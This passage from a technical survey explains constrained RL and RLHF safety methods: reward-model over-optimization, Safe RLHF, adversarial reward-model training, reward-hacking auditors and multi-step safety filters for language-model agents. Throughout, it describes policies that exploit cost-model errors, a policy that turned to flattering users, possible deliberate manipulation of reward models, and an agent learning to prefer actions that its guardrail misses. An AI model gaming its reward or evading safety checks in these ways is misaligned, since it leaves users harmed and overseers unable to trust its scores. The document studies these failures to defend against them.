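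Human labels raise the same problem. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) learns from recorded runs and comparisons of which segment is safer, then calibrates the result with yes-or-no safety labels on a random sample. In its experiments, the benchmark's cost function supplied both the comparisons and the labels, to deliberately exclude labelling errors. If a human labeller missed half of the unsafe runs, a calculated limit of 1% unsafe runs would correspond to a true limit of 2%.

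## Learned constraints that the policy itself can exploit

The faulty bumper switch missed 80% of contacts regardless of what the robot did. A learned cost model is accurate for some inputs and wrong for others, so a policy can earn more reward by moving towards inputs where the model is wrong. This can happen without an attacker. Designers still use learned models because they can't write a formula for many kinds of harm, such as dangerous written advice.

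### Policy optimization as a search for errors

Suppose the corridor robot can choose among 1,000 manoeuvres, and the cost model labels all of them as safe. It is right about 990 of them, which earn a reward of at most 90. The other ten earn 100, but they cut a corner so closely that the robot scrapes the wall. A robot that picks at random violates the true constraint 1% of the time, but a robot that maximizes reward violates it every time. The Lagrangian method doesn't help, because the measured cost is zero and the multiplier falls to zero.

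The violation rate grows with the amount of search. If the robot draws n manoeuvres at random and carries out the one with the highest reward, the chance of a violation is 1 − 0.99<sup>n</sup>, which is 10% for n = 10 and 63% for n = 100. With a model that is wrong about only one manoeuvre in 10,000, the chance is 1% for n = 100 and 63% for n = 10,000. Even with this model, a robot that searches all the manoeuvres violates the constraint every time.

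This result requires the cost model's errors to coincide with high reward. If the ten bad manoeuvres earned only 50, the robot would never choose them. But in a tempting problem, as defined earlier, the highest rewards require breaking the limit. The constraint rules out only the violations that the cost model detects, so those it misses remain available and may be the best options left.

### Why small-ball robustness is not enough

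An attacker who wants to hide a harmful input x from the cost model ĉ looks for a small change that lowers its score. Policy optimization looks for the highest reward that ĉ permits:

$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\hat c(x+\delta)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\max_{\pi}V_r(\pi)\;\;\text{subject to}\;\;V_{\hat c}(\pi)\le\kappa$$

The second problem has no ε, so the policy can visit any reachable state, however different that state is from the data used to train ĉ. Suppose a verifier proves that the cost model's label stays the same within one centimetre of each of 10,000 recorded positions. The proof doesn't cover a high-reward position that the robot finds half a metre from the nearest recorded position. If the label is wrong at a recorded position, the proof only guarantees that the model gives the same wrong label everywhere within one centimetre of it.

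### Over-optimization of learned rewards

The best evidence for this kind of exploitation comes from language models trained on learned rewards. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a reward model R learns scores that predict their choices. The predicted probability that people prefer response A to B is σ(R(A) − R(B)), where σ is the logistic function, so a difference of 2 gives 88%. The language model is the policy, and training raises the scores of its responses while a KL penalty usually keeps it close to the initial model.

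*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how far a reward model's score can be trusted. Human labels were too expensive, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They had it label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimized policies against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

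The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold scores follow

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\text{and}\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

where α and β depend on the reward model. Best-of-n means drawing n responses and keeping the one with the highest proxy score, as the robot did with its manoeuvres. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to n ≈ 150, and returns to its starting value at d = 4. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

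Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to responses outside the reward model's training data, where its scores no longer track quality. Random noise in the proxy can't fully explain the fall. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent noise of equal variance, both normally distributed, the gold score would rise by half as much as the proxy score instead of falling. Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the problem. A policy with 6 billion parameters reached its peak gold score at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion.

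The KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. It didn't raise the gold score at a given KL divergence, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their training settings. A limit on KL divergence also restricts something different from a norm ball. If the initial policy makes a mistake in 1% of responses, a policy that makes it in half of them can have a KL divergence of only 1.6, and one that always makes it can have a divergence of ln 100 ≈ 4.6. A limit of 5 would therefore permit a policy that exploits the mistake in every response.

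Methods that skip the reward model and train directly on the comparisons have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods' results, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. How the curve depends on the amount of preference data is less clear. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 study varied this amount but found no explicit law for it.

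Gao and colleagues also warned that their formulas might fail for models that can deliberately manipulate the reward model, which the GPT-3 models in their study could not do. That warning matters more for current models, which are far more capable.

### Constraints that cap the reward

If a reward model is useful only up to a certain score, a designer can stop the policy from going further. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, call this score the proxy point. Their most successful version solves

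$$\min_{\pi}\;\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_0)\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_i(\pi)=\theta_i\;\text{ for each reward model } i$$

where π<sub>0</sub> is the initial policy and θ<sub>i</sub> is the proxy point of reward model i. A CMDP normally limits harm, but here the constraint limits how much the policy can gain from an imperfect measure. Because the constraint is an equality, its multiplier can become negative, and the policy then loses by scoring above the proxy point.

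The tests used GPT-2, a small language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured word overlap with a reference answer, and the other measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. An average of other automatic text measures stood in for true quality. Across five training seeds, the constrained method reached higher final quality than ordinary RLHF, and it was more stable when training ran three times as long. Thresholds 10% above or below the proxy points gave worse results. The proxy points also depended on each other, so finding them jointly worked better than finding them separately.

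The method needs some access to true quality, because otherwise the designer can't locate the proxy points. Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and a second one, which is that the theory guarantees convergence only for the average of the policies during training. In the earlier corridor example, stopping at the wrong moment would have left a fast policy that broke the limit. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses the convergence problem with an update rule for constrained RLHF whose final policy converges.

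### Safe RLHF

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, applied the cost constraint to language models. Crowdworkers ranked responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and labelled each one safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm. A reward model learned from the helpfulness rankings, and a cost model learned from the harmlessness rankings and safety labels. The cost model was trained to give harmful responses positive scores and harmless ones negative scores.

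The original goal was a cost of at most zero for every response. Dai and colleagues considered this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they replaced it with a limit on the average:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big]+d\le 0$$

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, and d sets how strict the limit is. Dai and colleagues solve this with the Lagrangian method. This limit on the average cost is weaker than the corridor robot's limit because costs can be negative, so very harmless responses can offset harmful ones. If 90% of responses have a cost of −1 and 10% have a cost of +9, the average is zero.

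Safe RLHF fine-tuned Alpaca-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, in three rounds. From the second round on, researchers also searched for prompts that still produced harmful responses and added them to the training data. The share of harmful responses on the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and helpfulness improved. None of seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100, did as well as a multiplier adjusted during training.

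The cost model classified 95.6% of test responses correctly in the first round, but only 84.5% and 85.9% in the next two, possibly because the later data were harder. Crowdworkers agreed on safety only about two thirds of the time. But people judged the final responses, so the improvement can't be just a result of the policy exploiting the cost model's errors. Repeated labelling probably helped, since each round corrected the cost model on responses from the latest policy. Dai and colleagues didn't test how much further the policy could optimize before true harm rose again.

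Later methods changed how the constraint works:

- *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a guarantee that the trained model meets the limit with high probability.
- *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty instead of an adjusted multiplier.
- *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the method to models that also process images.
- *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and balances reward against cost while it generates text.

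These methods make the constraint stricter, simpler or easier to apply, but they don't correct errors in the cost model. In the example with 1,000 manoeuvres, the ten bad ones have a measured cost of zero. A robot that chose only those ten would pass any test of its measured cost, at any level of statistical confidence.

### Adversarially trained reward models

Another approach is to find the model's errors before the policy does. Amodei and colleagues suggested training reward models against an adversary in 2016, but didn't build one. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, did so with a method called Adv-RM. They train a language model to write responses that maximize

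$$R_1(x,y)-\lambda R_2(x,y)\quad\text{while}\quad R_1(x,y)>T(x)$$

where R<sub>1</sub> is the reward model under attack, R<sub>2</sub> is a second reward model, and T(x) is the average score of ordinary responses to the prompt. Responses that R<sub>1</sub> rates highly and R<sub>2</sub> rates very poorly are probably bad.

The table shows how often different searches fooled a reward model on test prompts, with a larger model as the judge of true quality. In the strict test, a response counted as fooling the reward model only if it scored above average on that model and more than 1.96 standard deviations below average on the judge.

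| Search method | Success, standard test | Success, strict test |
|---|---|---|
| Replace words with synonyms | 18.8% | 0% |
| Change the style of the text | 0% | 0% |
| Continue ordinary RLHF past its best point | 7.6% | 1.3% |
| Adv-RM | 100% | 100% |

A reward model can therefore withstand small edits and still fail badly on responses that a policy could learn to write. But ordinary RLHF rarely found the worst failures, even when it ran for three times as many steps as gave the best results. It optimizes for a high score and produces bad responses only as a side effect, whereas Adv-RM searches for them directly. The policy in ordinary training is therefore a weaker attacker, though longer training may make it stronger.

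Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of these responses to the training data as examples of bad answers, trained a new reward model and repeated the attack. After two rounds the attack no longer worked. RLHF with the new reward models could run for three times as many steps before the policy began to exploit them. However, the attack searches for responses on which two models disagree, so it can miss errors that both models share.

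*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) describes the policy in RLHF as an adaptive adversary and compares several kinds of adversarial training. Training against one kind of attack often gave little protection against others. For example, models trained to resist word swaps, or small changes in the vectors that represent words, could still give a text a higher score after an unrelated sentence was inserted. Combining methods made the models more robust, reduced exploitation during RLHF and produced better language models.

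In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead train a detector. One policy searches for flaws in a fixed reward model, while an "auditor" learns to use the reward model's internal activity to recognize responses that exploit them. During RLHF, the auditor lowers the reward for suspicious responses. A policy trained to exploit a reward for code also flattered users more, and an auditor trained in one domain helped in others, so the flaws had something in common across tasks.

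Pessimism avoids the need to find each error. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) looks for the policy that does best under an adversarially chosen reward model. In simplified form, this is

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{R\in\mathcal R}V_R(\pi)$$

where 𝓡 contains the reward models that fit the human comparisons reasonably well. The formula resembles a robust MDP with an uncertainty set of rewards instead of dynamics. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains a reward model to be pessimistic in advance, so that a policy can maximize its score without a KL penalty.

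The same idea works for costs. If nobody has labelled the ten bad manoeuvres, some cost models that fit the existing labels will rate them as dangerous, and a pessimistic robot will avoid them. But if people wrongly labelled those manoeuvres safe, every model that fits the labels will also rate them safe.

### Language models as controlled systems

A cost model that scores one response at a time can also miss harm that develops later. In *Human-AI Safety*, Bajcsy and Fisac (2024) give the example of a child who asks a chatbot for help with cooking. Telling the child to take a bowl is harmless in itself, but the child may microwave a metal one three messages later. They therefore treat the conversation as a game against a disturbance, as with the braking car. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) built and tested filters of this kind for language model agents.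 The table compares the elements of these problems.

| Element | Braking car | Chatbot (Bajcsy and Fisac) | Shopping agent (Pandya and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Distance and speed | The AI's internal representation of the conversation | The AI's internal representation of the web page |
| Action | Braking | The next word or sentence | A change to the cart |
| Disturbance | A push of up to 1 m/s² | Anything the user may do within a predicted bound | No worst case, only an average over outcomes |
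| Failure | Hitting the wall | Serious harm to the user, such as injury or financial ruin | A cart over budget at checkout |
| Safe set | At least v²/8 metres of room | States from which some way of replying avoids failure, whatever the user does within the bound | Carts that the agent can still bring under budget |

For the chatbot, the safety value satisfies a version of the Isaacs equation:

$$V(z)=\max_{a}\min_{h\in H(z)}\min\big\{\ell(z),\;\mathbb{E}[V(z')]\big\}$$

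Here z is the AI's internal state, a is its output, and H(z) is the set of things the user may do next. The margin ℓ is negative when the AI judges that the user may have come to harm. In the cooking example, a safety filter based on this value would change the advice to "take a microwave-safe bowl".

### What depends on the model of the user

Bajcsy and Fisac prove that a filtered system that starts in a safe state never enters a failure state, as long as the user stays within the bound H and the filter correctly predicts whether its fallback will work. Engineers can measure a bound for wind or friction, but nobody has a comparable bound on human behaviour. If H includes everything a user could possibly do, almost no cooking advice is safe, because someone could misuse any of it. If H is narrower, the guarantee ends as soon as a user does something outside it. For example, if each user reply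 independently has a 99.9% chance of falling within H, about 5% of conversations with 50 user replies would contain at least one outside it.

The theorem also defines failure by the AI's own judgement. If a remark hurts a user and the AI doesn't notice, the system can still meet the formal condition throughout. Bajcsy and Fisac expect learned models to allow only statistical assurances for the foreseeable future, which leave room for rare but severe failures.

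### Recovery instead of refusal

Most guardrails block outputs that they classify as unsafe. Pandya and colleagues argue that doing nothing can also be dangerous, for example when an AI is steering a car towards an obstacle. Their guardrail, ReGuard, is a small language model that learns from simulated outcomes to detect danger and to choose an action that leads out of it.

The shopping task shows why the guardrail has to look several steps ahead. Suppose the budget is $50, and the cart holds items that cost $20, $18, $15, $12, $10, $9, $8 and $8, or $100 in total. The agent has time to remove three items. If it removes the three most expensive, the total falls to $47. If it first removes an $8 item, the lowest total it can still reach is $54. A guardrail that checks only the next step would allow that removal, because it brings the total closer to the budget.

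In a simulated driving task with text descriptions of the road, ReGuard reached the goal safely in 77% of runs, compared with 85% for a guardrail that was given the true positions. General language models that received only instructions did so in at most 40%. A guardrail that stopped the simulation when it detected danger had the lowest failure rate, but it completed no more runs than an agent without a guardrail, and a real car can't avoid a crash this way. In the shopping task, ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, the same as GPT-4o without special training.

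Pandya and colleagues also tested ReGuard as an adviser to a simulated driver, played by another language model. Its advice raised the success rate from 45% to 64%, and from 26% to 42% with a driver that responded only to urgent warnings. ReGuard received the correct steering action in these tests and only had to phrase it persuasively. Both drivers were fixed models, so the results don't show how real people would respond.

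ReGuard has no worst-case guarantee, because it uses a single estimate of the true state and averages over what may happen next. It also needs a simulator that reports harm reliably, and it must be retrained for each new definition of harm. In the driving task, its most common error was to overestimate its ability to recover. It flagged only 56% of the actions after which its fallback would fail. The agents in these tests had not trained with ReGuard in place. An agent trained with it could learn to favour the unflagged 44% whenever they earned more reward, just as the corridor robot chose the ten manoeuvres that its cost model had wrongly labelled as safe.
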